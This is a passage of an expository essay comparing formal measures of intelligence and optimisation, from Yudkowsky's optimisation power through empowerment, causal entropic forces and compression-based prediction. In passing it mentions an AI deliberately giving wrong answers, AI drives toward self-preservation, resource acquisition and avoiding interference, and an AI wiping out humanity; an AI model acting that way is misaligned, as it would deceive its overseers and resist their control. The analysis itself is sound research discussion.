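Breadth raises a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) accepts that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but argues that any way of reducing this ability to a single linear quantity would be arbitrary. On this view, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and an excellent result on one type of task is little evidence of how well the system will do on others.

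### Objections to the measure

Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised most of the main objections. One imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, only because he can think of an action that would not occur to Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another reader had asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't directly equate intelligence with bits of optimisation power in an arbitrary domain.

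Requiring success across many domains does not solve the password case, because money is useful in almost all of them. Counting the account balance as a resource works better, since the idiot then achieves a lot only by spending a lot, and his efficiency is unremarkable. However, the evaluator has to decide which of a person's advantages are resources and which are part of their intelligence, which is hard because the password is knowledge in a person's head, just as calculus is.

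The reverse case is a brilliant AI that has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside itself. Its optimisation power is zero, however well it thinks, because it steers nothing. This is a serious problem for optimisation power as a definition of intelligence, but less so as a way to judge danger. Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization* that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. An AI whose actions wiped out humanity would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it "really" intelligent.

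Another of the 2008 objections casts doubt on even that claim. Imagine an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. Chance would satisfy this goal about half the time, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit. Yet it might vaporise the coin and then build a gigantic structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. *Measuring Optimization Power* includes a version of the measure that would reflect this. It scores a plan, instead of an outcome, by the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. Very few plans would make the AI as certain about the coin, so this one would score a great many bits. To use this version, the evaluator must know how much the AI values each outcome, not just how it ranks them.

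Another objection is that the measure finds optimisation in ordinary physics. Under the principle of least action, a physical system follows a path along which a quantity called the action is stationary, and in simple cases as small as possible. A commenter asked whether the principle was therefore infinitely intelligent, since the paths it gives for orbiting bodies always have a smaller action than any the commenter could devise. The article's partial answer is that we should describe something as optimising only if no better description makes that unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that it wants to. Physicists can calculate the motion of planets step by step from the forces on them, so assuming that the planets have a goal doesn't improve the predictions. In chess, by contrast, we can often predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to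 predict its moves.

This condition depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention their goals. The condition also only tells us when to apply the formula. If we apply it to the planets anyway, their exact path is one among infinitely many, so the score has no upper limit.

One reader felt that a system that climbs a single hill is less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if both end up somewhere equally rare. A reply warned that if easy methods count for little, then playing checkers takes no optimisation power, like water running downhill, because a program can now play it provably correctly. Others objected that a process can follow a known, deterministic method and still be optimising. A later reply agreed, and called the checkers program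 the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

A smaller target can be easier to hit than a larger one. One reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must never differ, so only all zeros or all ones will do, and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Millions of times more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but writing the song is much harder. The reply was that the first task looks easy only to a mind that sees the pattern. A system that tried outputs at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would find it harder than the song. On this account, we are impressed by how hard a task would be for us, which is a more complicated quantity than optimisation power.

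### Reading preferences off behaviour

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows what the system prefers. If the evaluator infers this from the system's behaviour alone, the measure becomes trivial. If a coin is tossed 30 times, a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence would have hit a target of one in 2³⁰, or 30 bits. Likewise, a rock would get the highest possible score if we supposed that it preferred its present position to all others. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, compares this problem with the argument that any series of choices fits some utility function. Dovetail does not think the problem is fatal, but holds that a good definition has to deal with it.

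Yudkowsky addresses this problem by requiring that the supposed preferences shorten a message describing a series of events. Stating a mind's preferences and power at the start adds to the message, but should save more than that in describing what follows. For the 30 coin tosses, specifying the preferred sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits later, so there is no gain. Preferences that stay stable for longer than the evaluator's observations do better, because the evaluator can infer them from earlier behaviour and then test them on later behaviour. Some behaviour fails the test because it fits no ranking. In evolution, for example, one version of a gene can outcompete a second, which outcompetes a third, which outcompetes the first, and going round that cycle does not count as optimisation.

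We have reason to talk about a system's preferences only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour better, or more briefly, than describing its mechanism. Suppose that without a thermostat, a room would be equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures each evening, but the thermostat always brings it to 20 degrees. Listing the temperatures for a hundred evenings would take 500 bits, and "it prefers 20 degrees" takes far fewer. But "it turns the heating on below 20" is just as short and lets us predict just as much, so we have no reason to talk about the thermostat's preferences. We do have a reason with a chess engine, at least if we can't work out its moves in advance.

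A pure sequence predictor can get a high score if the evaluator supplies the ranking of outcomes. If the evaluator ranks by accuracy and each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting 20 digits in a row correctly scores 20 bits. Like the calculator's exam marks, these bits are not evidence of agency unless something else shows that the ranking is the system's own.

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space with flexible superconducting cables, an extremely good solution to the problem of carrying electricity, whatever the electricity is for. (Empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can influence its own future observations, takes this further and names no final goal at all.)

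### Adding utilities to the ranking

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, the middle one always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The measure can therefore give a gamble a higher score than a better certain outcome. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, where utility represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. One action guarantees the middle outcome, which has a utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best or the worst outcome. Its average utility is only 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits.

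One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* distinguishes optimisation, which only requires that a state move up a ranking, from agency. An agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results, such as a 70 per cent chance of something good and a 60 per cent chance of something better, so it needs to know how much better the second outcome is. On this view, natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) would be optimisation without agency, because they neither compare outcomes in this way nor choose between actions.

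It has proved difficult to build utilities into the measure. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a sensible score should not change when someone rescales the utilities. Alex Altair's attempt to define optimisation power by the rate at which utility changes ran into this problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility relative to that of the worst outcome, u_w:

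OP(x) = −log₂( Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_w) over outcomes x′ at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_w) over all outcomes ).

The article rejects this formula because the score depends on the worst outcome, even one that has no chance of happening. An example with three equally likely outcomes shows that adding a sufficiently terrible imaginary outcome raises the score to its original value, rather than making it arbitrarily low as the article says.

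| Outcome achieved | Utility | Original score | Score with utilities | Score with utilities after adding an impossible outcome at −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 1.58 | 0.93 | 1.58 |
| Middle | 9 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Worse, the formula can give a lower score to a greater improvement. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead of 9, reaching the best outcome would be a much greater improvement on the alternatives, but its score would fall from 0.93 to 0.14.

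mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, then asked whether any formula could do everything they wanted. They required that the score vary smoothly, ignore the zero and unit of the utility scale, equal zero when expected utility stays the same, and rise whenever expected utility rises. They also wanted the score of a gamble to be the average of the scores of its parts. They proved that any measure that meets all these conditions is just expected utility with some choice of zero and unit, and so is unlikely to offer new insight.

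Giving up the averaging condition allows a proposal by Scott Garrabrant. It asks how far the default distribution would have to shift, at minimum, to give an expected utility as high as the action does. The usual measure of such shifts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with it the formula is

OP(a) = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with expected utility at least as high as that of action a.

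This measure gives no credit for wasted effort, because it counts only the smallest sufficient shift. But it gives an infinite score to any action that guarantees the best outcome when the default does not, even just turning over a coin. Yudkowsky's original measure gives that action 1 bit, which seems much more reasonable.

### Making the world easy to describe

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, linked utilities to bits in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that a model considers likely and long ones to states it considers unlikely, and a state with probability P takes −log₂P bits. Wentworth turns an agent's utility function into a model, M, that treats preferred states as if they were likely:

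P(x | M) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(x′).

If three states have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities under M are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and their descriptions take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected length of a description of the world, in a code that gives shorter descriptions to the states the agent prefers.

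The expected length is the entropy of the world, which measures how unpredictable it is, plus the divergence between how the world is likely to turn out and the model M. When the agent cannot change the entropy, it can shorten the expected length only by making the world look more like M. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang described this as the reverse of training a predictive model. An optimiser changes the world to match the model, rather than changing the model to match the world. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so a formula alone would not show which one a system was doing. We would have to find out whether the model or the world changes when they disagree.

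The equivalence is exact, but it does not provide a natural unit for optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the bits saved by ten, although the agent would make the same choices. Another commenter on Wentworth's post, localdeity, objected that optimising need not make the world much simpler. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them, describing one of the remaining states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, however strongly the agent wants to avoid the others.

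### Optimisation without an optimiser

Yudkowsky assumes a system with preferences and measures the outcome. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint considers the whole physical process and does not assume that any part of it has preferences. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way.

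Flint's opening example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can still reach the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint overstates this when he says it works for any number the computer can represent. In his code, an estimate of 0 stays at 0, −5 leads to minus the square root of two, and 100 sends the estimates towards infinity. These failures fit his more general point that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer returns to its target.

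A team of people building a house forms a much more robust system. If someone removes a few walls at night, the team puts them back the next day. A satellite is not an optimising system by this definition, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not one either, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. The billiard balls also show how Flint avoids the trivialisation objection. We could declare afterwards that their final arrangement was the target, but a disturbance along the way would have led them to a different one.

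The same test deals with two awkward cases that Daniel Filan had raised. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so a measure based on improbability may count it as an optimiser. Flint says it is not part of an optimising system, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Filan also asked whether a person's liver optimises for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

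A tree is his clearest case of a system with no separate optimiser. It grows from a seed or sapling towards one of many possible full-grown shapes. It recovers if someone cuts off a branch, and may even sprout a new trunk from the stump. Natural selection produced trees but does not drive the growth of any particular one. The DNA is not a separate optimiser either, because every cell has a copy, changing a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. So the tree optimises as a whole, and no part of it works on the rest the way a builder works on a house.

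Flint places optimising systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimising one, a tree is an optimising system but not an agent, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain place is both an optimising system and an agent. He compares optimising systems on three scales. Robustness is the number and size of the disturbances a system can overcome. A barrier could stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot could lift the ball over it. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change, such as an edit to a few of the robot's memory cells, can give the system a new target without making it less robust.

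Flint does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target must be. One natural measure would be the logarithm of the ratio between them, so that a basin of 1,024 equally likely states and a single target state would give 10 bits. Even then, very simple systems would qualify as optimisers. *Defining optimization* accepts that anything that settles into a stable state is an optimiser, and treats agents as the more interesting kind. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like agency, but it is not enough by itself. A thermostat corrects for an open window, is clearly separate from the air it heats, and has a dial that changes its target, but hardly anyone would say that it selects its actions in pursuit of a goal.

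## Measures of control that name no final goal

Measuring optimisation power requires a ranking of outcomes, and it is hard to say where that ranking should come from. Several researchers have tried to do without one. They keep the idea that an intelligent system has some control over its surroundings, but they measure that control without considering what the system uses it for.

### Empowerment

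Bacteria do better with more sugar, chimpanzees with higher status, and people with more money. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, suggested that all three provide more options. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive long enough to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Othello players similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

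Simply counting the available actions would be crude, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of *n* actions, Aⁿ, and later gets back an observation, S. The mutual information between the two, I(Aⁿ; S), is the number of bits that the observation reveals on average about which actions the agent took. It depends on how often the agent uses each sequence. Empowerment is the highest value it can have:

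E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all probability distributions for Aⁿ.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that in a deterministic world where the agent can see exactly where it is, an agent maximising empowerment goes to the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of actions. Suppose a robot on a three-by-three grid can stay put or move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. From the centre it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂5, or about 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.58 bits.

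| Steps ahead | From the centre | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

With four steps the robot can get anywhere from anywhere, so the centre loses its advantage. Even without a named goal, someone has to choose how far ahead to look, and that choice determines whether the centre is better than a corner.

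Noise and poor sensors both lower empowerment. If the floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to a random cell, its empowerment is zero. If its only sensor registers whether it is in the centre, its empowerment there is 1 bit, however many cells it can reach. Klyubin and colleagues intended the measure to depend on sensors. They write that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know that you have this control. Their later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism". Maximising empowerment gives an animal that lives in total darkness no reason to keep its eyes, unless it can produce a flash that they can see. In that case, maximising empowerment means keeping both the eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not flashing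 is useful.

Empowerment also measures an agent's situation, not its choices. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that only potential influence counts, so a robot that sits in the centre and never moves still has 2.32 bits of empowerment. But an agent can use the measure as a motive by working out which of the places it can reach would leave it most empowered. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, traces human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun to this motive. It concedes that empowerment can't be the only value, because organisms that valued nothing else would never mate.

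### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, turned keeping options open into a physical law and proposed it as a first step towards a formal link between intelligence and entropy. From its present state, X, a system could follow many different paths over the next τ seconds. Its causal path entropy, S_c(X, τ), is higher when there are more such paths and their probabilities are more even. Wissner-Gross and Freer imagine a force that pushes the system in whichever direction raises this entropy fastest:

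F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

Here T_c sets the strength of the push and τ sets how far ahead it looks.

They simulated four systems under this force. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. They attributed this to the upright pole's ability to swing easily to any other angle, which leaves more futures open to it. The third simulation copied tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc from inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the handles of a string, which pulled an object within their reach.

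Wissner-Gross and Freer write that, to their knowledge, the last two results were the first time a simple physical process had completed such standard tests of animal cognition. The news service Inside Science reported their suggestion that intelligent behaviour stems from an impulse to seize control of future events. It called this the exact opposite of the usual science-fiction plot, in which machines become intelligent first and then try to take over the world.

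The physicist Hilbert Kappen doubts that the force exists in these examples. Suppose a walker on an endless line tosses a coin before each step. There are 1,024 equally likely ten-step paths from any starting point, so the path entropy is 10 bits everywhere and rises in no direction. In *Comment* (2013), Kappen shows that the same is true of any system of this general kind if the noise is the same in every state, as it is in all four simulations. Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on the boundaries of the allowed region to make some states better than others. But collisions with the walls are elastic, and Kappen argues that a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that doesn't, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. He allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, though not the particle or the pole. If he is right, something other than the stated entropy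 produced at least the two simpler behaviours.

Other critics accepted the simulations but not the claims about intelligence. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), the science writer Philip Ball defends the paper as the kind of "what if" exercise that physicists often find useful, but thinks that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, went much too far. The video says that the software can earn money trading stocks "without being told to do so". Ball wonders whether it made any money or just did reasonably well in a simple simulation. He quotes the AI researcher Ernest Davis, who says that physicists may like a short equation that produces what looks like elementary intelligence, but AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about brevity.

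Intelligent agents often keep their options open because options are useful for many goals, but something that keeps its options open isn't necessarily intelligent. Doing so can even be stupid. Checkmate ends a chess game, so a player who cared only about having moves available would avoid winning for as long as possible.

### Intelligence as success at convergent goals

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar definition by starting from goals. She objects to scoring every agent by one fixed goal, as universal intelligence does with reward. It would be a mistake, she writes, to call a paperclip maximiser (a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible) unintelligent because it makes so few staples. But a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want energy, and might both harness the nuclear energy of stars. Taylor therefore proposes,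 as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, the means that are useful for almost any end. The definition says "tends to" so that a capable agent isn't marked down for bad luck.

This lets Taylor reverse the approach of decision theorists, who usually begin with a utility function and ask how well an agent serves it. She would begin with all the agents that share some architecture, score each on how well it gains the convergent means, and then compare agents with equal scores. If they still behave differently, she would check whether something like a final goal explains the difference. It does for the two maximisers, because they behave much alike for a long time and then manufacture different things.

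Her simplest example is an agent at a junction that can go left or right and must then stay on that side forever. The agent assigns a value to each of the three places. The values of left and right can be anything, but the junction's value must equal the larger of the two, since the agent can always choose the better side. We could call the two free values the agent's goals. Changing only the junction's value would make the agent malfunction rather than give it different goals.

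Real systems are much harder to separate in this way. Taylor suggests that a mouse brain may encode learned values for various situations without an underlying utility function. Goals and intelligence may not vary independently either. An extremely impatient agent would neglect to gather energy, and one that wanted to die as fast as possible would get a very low score, even if it pursued that goal ingeniously.

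One commenter replied that Taylor had found a theorem, not a definition. Convergent means matter in games with many turns, because what an agent gains now helps it later, but an agent can show intelligence in any game, including one with a single turn. Taylor answered that important achievements such as inventing new technology take many turns, and that she is mainly interested in AI that is dangerous because it pursues convergent goals. An evaluator could measure accuracy on one-off questions, but would then rate as unintelligent a system that deliberately gave wrong answers, and she wants a measure that also works for misaligned systems. That is a good reason to use her measure to assess risk, but it fails as a definition of intelligence, because gathering energy has nothing to do with how clever an agent's answer to a single hard maths question is.

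Another commenter pointed out that two agents may control the same number of bits without controlling the same ones. Their abilities increasingly overlap only as each gains control of a great deal, so we may learn little about weak systems from this convergence.

### Information shared between state, action and outcome

Empowerment measures influence in one direction, from actions to later observations. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a two-way measure that they call bi-predictability, or P. It is the information that the present state S and the action A together share with the next state S′, as a fraction of the total information in all three:

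P = I(S, A; S′) ÷ (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a quantity in bits. Take a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and a switch that someone presses at random half the time. The lamp's present state, the press and the lamp's next state each have an entropy of 1 bit. The first two fix the third, so they share 1 bit with it, and P is 1/3. A lamp with no switch that simply alternated between on and off would score 1/2. Hafez and colleagues prove that no classical system can score higher, because the shared information can't exceed either the entropy of the outcome or the combined entropy of state and action, and the smaller of these is at most half the total. (Entangled quantum systems can reach 1.)

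They also compare two kinds of uncertainty. Forward uncertainty is how unsure we are of the outcome once we know the state and the action. For the lamp with a switch, it is zero. Backward uncertainty is how unsure we are of the state and action once we know the outcome. For the lamp, it is 1 bit, since a lit lamp may have been on already or may have just come on. ΔH is forward uncertainty minus backward uncertainty, so the lamp's ΔH is −1 bit.

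Hafez and colleagues say that a system has agency if its state doesn't fully determine its actions, its actions affect what happens next, and ΔH is not zero. They call it intelligent only if it also learns, monitors its own P, and changes what it can observe, do and bring about when P shows a problem.

Their first experiment used a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which moves chaotically but takes no actions. Across 600 simulations, P averaged about 0.47 and ΔH was almost exactly zero. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot trained by reinforcement learning, P was 0.33 and ΔH was −0.56. They then disturbed the trained robots in eight ways, for example by adding noise to the sensors or increasing gravity. A monitor that tracked P, ΔH and the two uncertainties detected 89.3 per cent of the disturbances, while a monitor that tracked reward detected 44.0 per cent. Its median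 delay was 42 measurement windows, compared with 184 for the reward monitor. Part of this advantage comes from having four signals, any of which could raise the alarm, although the median delay with P alone was only 74 windows.

In conversations between a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and three larger ones, P and ΔH detected all the contradictions, changes of subject and irrelevant remarks that the experimenters inserted. But P correlated significantly with an AI judge's ratings of quality in only 44 per cent of the test conditions, compared with 85 per cent for a measure of structural similarity. P therefore seems useful for detecting such disruptions, but not for measuring whether a conversation makes sense.

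Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence. But a system can meet their conditions for agency without pursuing a goal. A machine that tossed a coin to decide whether to press the lamp's switch would meet all three, while a chess engine that always played the same move in the same position would fail the first. Their evidence that language models have a choice is that the software picks words partly at random, so switching off the randomness would apparently remove the model's agency. The coin-tossing machine would also stop counting as an agent if the lamp merely kept a record of its previous state and of each press. The outcome would then reveal both, so ΔH would be zero and the machine would fail the third condition.

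The standard for intelligence is strict in a different way, because a system has to compute P from its own experience. Hafez and colleagues cite a biological precedent, the thalamus, which is a part of the brain that receives copies of sensory and motor signals. They don't claim that it computes P, so it is unclear whether people would meet the standard.

P is not a measure of control either, because the pendulum scores higher than the robot even though it takes no actions. The numerator of P adds what the state alone predicts to what the action contributes. Only the action's contribution reflects control, and it is zero for the pendulum.

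### How close these measures come to power

Power in the ordinary sense is the ability to get what you want, whatever that turns out to be. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of such power, which combines a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list if they pursued it. They prove that a high score on this measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, because someone who can bring about any of several outcomes at will must have actions that lead to different outcomes.

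The reverse does not hold. Suppose a person has one of four goals, and a robot assistant can give them either of two control panels for three rounds. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none in each round, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second has a button for each goal. The person can press one button once, in any round, or never press one, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations without traps like this one, and the rankings by empowerment and by a bound based on goal attainment still had an average correlation of only 0.58.

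So empowerment is an upper limit on power, not the same thing, because it counts control over trivia as fully as control over what matters. The difference may not make an agent that seeks empowerment much safer. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines agency as a balance of curiosity and empowerment. Kapelko links acquiring resources and avoiding interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both curiosity and empowerment, but asserts these links without deriving them and admits that the definition has weak formal foundations. The connection is still plausible, because a destroyed robot can reach no cells and one locked in a corner can reach very few.

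A measure of control can therefore imply agency even if it names no final goal. An agent that maximises empowerment, or plans ahead to follow a causal entropic force, has its own goal, which is close to power. Taylor's definition includes the pursuit of power more explicitly, since it scores agents on how well they gain the means to other ends. Having empowerment, however, requires no motive. A thermostat that can sense whether its heater has warmed the room may have up to 1 bit of empowerment each time it sets the switch. A pure sequence predictor has none, however good its forecasts are, because its outputs do not affect what it observes next.

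## Prediction and learning: scoring what a system knows or can learn

A forecaster whose forecasts change nothing has zero empowerment, however much it knows. Many researchers nevertheless treat prediction as the core of intelligence, and others would score how efficiently a system learns. Neither approach specifies a goal for the system, although researchers tend to reintroduce goals when they try to fill the gaps in these approaches.

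### Prediction and compression

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction in papers of 1964 and 1978, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* traces universal intelligence back to it. AIXI uses this method to forecast and a separate calculation to choose actions. On its own, the method only forecasts. Suppose we have seen a string x of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff considers every program whose output begins with x, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The total weight is

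M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over every program p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. For example, suppose that only two programs fit the string 010101. A 5-bit program alternates forever, and a 10-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of about 97 per cent that the next symbol is 0.

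We can compare two predictors by counting how many bits each would need to record what happened. An outcome that a predictor gave probability P takes −log₂P bits, as in Wentworth's descriptions of the world. Suppose it rains on six days out of eight, and each forecaster never changes its stated chance of rain.

| Announced chance of rain | Bits per wet day | Bits per dry day | Total for eight days |
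|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 2 | 6.49 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 13.37 |

The 75 per cent forecaster beats the 50 per cent one by about a bit and a half. We should not just count correct guesses, because that would rate a 99 per cent forecaster the same as the 75 per cent one. Both expect rain on the same days, but the 99 per cent forecaster scores worse than the 50 per cent one because it is so confident of rain on the two dry days.

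These totals are almost exactly the file sizes we would get by using each predictor to compress the data. A technique called arithmetic coding gives every possible sequence its own slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the probability that the predictor assigned to it, and then records a binary number that falls inside the slice. Wider slices need fewer digits, and the file is never more than two bits longer than the predictor's total. Over 800 days with the same proportion of rain, the 75 per cent forecaster would produce a file of about 650 bits instead of 800. We can also turn any compressor into a predictor by assigning a probability of 2^(−L) to each sequence that it compresses to L bits. A better predictor of some data is therefore a better compressor of the same data, and vice versa.

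Whoever unpacks the file needs a copy of the predictor. A predictor that had memorised the week's weather would need no bits to record it, so a fair comparison must either use data the predictor could not have seen or add the predictor's length to the total. Solomonoff's weights impose a similar penalty on long programs. If a program of K bits describes the source of the data, his method needs only about K bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the beginning, however many predictions it makes. But no computer can run his method or AIXI.

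Code length also combines the patterns a predictor missed with the randomness no predictor could anticipate. For example, no predictor can average less than one bit per toss on a fair coin. A high total may therefore reflect a weak predictor or noisy data, so only comparisons on the same data are informative.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, tests how far compression goes towards solving problems. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and looks for short programs that reproduce the examples in a visual puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. AlexNot uses compression to choose between explanations, but it also needs an evolutionary search and a set of built-in pattern-matchers to find them. Not everyone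 agrees that the shortest explanation is the best. Michael Timothy Bennett, for instance, judges explanations by their "weakness", favouring the one that rules out the least.

### Adding the ability to benefit

Chen thinks prediction is the best of the existing definitions but leaves out something essential. A student allows 30 minutes to walk to school, notices after 20 minutes that she is only halfway, and starts to run. Her ability to predict explains how she knows she will be late, but not why she runs. Under this definition, two people who foresee rain would count as equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. Weather-forecasting systems would also count as intelligent, and Chen believes most people would disagree.

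Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The benefit depends on what Chen calls "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and assigning a value to one's situation. Gainability is separate from prediction because you should be able to predict the end of your own chess game just as well as the end of one on television, but you have to find a move only in your own game.

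This addition brings goals back. Chen writes that an intelligent subject must have the motivation to gain, and that its values belong to it even when it values something else more than itself, as a parent who works hard for a family might. Legg and Hutter only require an evaluator to supply rewards, so Chen's definition assumes more agency than theirs. Under Chen's definition, a superintelligence would necessarily have its own goals.

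The examples don't seem strong enough to justify this. The person without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, in which case they haven't failed to act intelligently. People may also hesitate to call a weather system intelligent because it can only forecast the weather. It would be much harder to deny the intelligence of a system that could forecast court rulings, chemical reactions and the reception of a new novel, even if it gained nothing from its forecasts.

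Gainability also combines two separable abilities, predicting what each action would lead to and choosing between the actions. A forecaster with no preferences could list fifty things the student might do and predict when each would get her to school. Only the choice requires a ranking, which the student can provide. So a system could have most of what Chen wants to add without having a goal, as long as someone else decides which outcomes are good.

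### Low error as a score and as a goal

Some researchers doubt that we can separate prediction from goals. The argument is that a predictor minimises error, so it is optimising, and low error is its goal. Chen discusses Gamez's claim that an AI system's predictive accuracy is the same as its ability to achieve its goal, and replies that this is true only of systems built for a single goal. Chen also discusses a claim by Tjøstheim and Stephens that prediction error works as a negative reward for living things.

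A more basic reply is that a score, a training process and a finished system are different things. An evaluator who ranks forecasters by code length has a standard for judging them, just as an examiner has a standard for judging a calculator. Training does optimise, because it repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. But the trained network may be just a function that turns inputs into probabilities. It makes each forecast without access to the right answer, and it need not compare possible forecasts by how well they would score.

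Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk from 2018, gives the example of a translation system that knows everything about history, chemistry and human motivation, because such knowledge makes for better translations. It still only takes in one string of characters and puts out another. Drexler thinks that it would be superintelligent but not an agent. Its training rewarded good translations, but it does not follow that the finished system tries to bring them about. (Training could also produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that runs its own internal search for outcomes it ranks highly, so the system's training score can't settle the matter either way.)

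In ordinary forecasting, a system that aimed for low error would behave like one that only reported its probabilities, because reporting them accurately gives the lowest expected error. If the true chance of rain is 75 per cent, the average log loss is 0.81 bits for a forecast of 75 per cent, 1 bit for 50 per cent and 1.67 bits for 99 per cent. The forecasts would therefore not reveal whether the system was aiming for a good score.

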